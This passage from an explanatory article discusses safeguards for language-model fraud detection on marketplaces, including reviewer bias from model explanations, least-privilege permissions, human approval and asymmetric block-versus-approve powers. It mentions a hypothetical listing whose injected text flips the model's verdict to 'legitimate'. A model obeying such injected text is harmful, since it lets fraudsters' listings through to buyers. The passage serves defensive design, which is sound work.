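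A platform could have reviewers record a first judgement before they see the model's summary, or show them arguments on both sides. It could also base the summary on data the suspect can't write. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes such a system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A conventional model scores each account from its payment patterns, and a language model writes an explanation of the score, such as an unusual rise in incoming payments. Analysts said this helped them decide sooner whether an alert needed further investigation. But faster decisions may not be more accurate, and people in Palod and colleagues' study found one-sided explanations persuasive even when the explanations were wrong.

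Few fraud studies measure the effect on people. In Gabani's survey, only three of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation reported evidence from reviewers or users, or from a comparable evaluation of investigations. Gabani recommends that studies report reviewers' accuracy and workload, and how often they rely too much on the model.

### Limiting what an approval can do

None of these checks is certain to catch a wrong verdict, so official advice focuses on limiting the damage a wrong verdict can do. David C advises developers to put more effort into fixed, non-AI rules that constrain a system's actions than into keeping malicious text away from the model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends giving a model as few permissions as possible and requiring human approval for high-risk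 actions.

The centre's examples of high-risk actions include sending external emails and changing access permissions. For a fraud detector, the risky action is approving a listing, which may happen thousands of times an hour. Gabani suggests that operators specify which model outputs trigger an automatic action, which go to a person, and which trigger nothing.

A marketplace could give the model more power to block than to approve. A "fraud" verdict alone could hold a listing for review, but a "legitimate" verdict could not cancel a warning from the price check or the account records. Injected text in the drill listing could then change the model's verdict to "legitimate", but the low price and new account would still send the listing to a person. The drawback is that people would have more listings to review.

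A less costly option is to let the model approve a listing with restrictions. The platform could limit a new shop to ten orders and hold the payments until buyers confirm delivery. If the drill seller got past the model, the platform could refund the buyers before any money reached the seller. An honest newcomer would wait longer for payment but could start trading and build a history. These limits would be less effective against a fraudster who opens hundreds of accounts, so the platform would also need to look for links between accounts, such as shared bank details.
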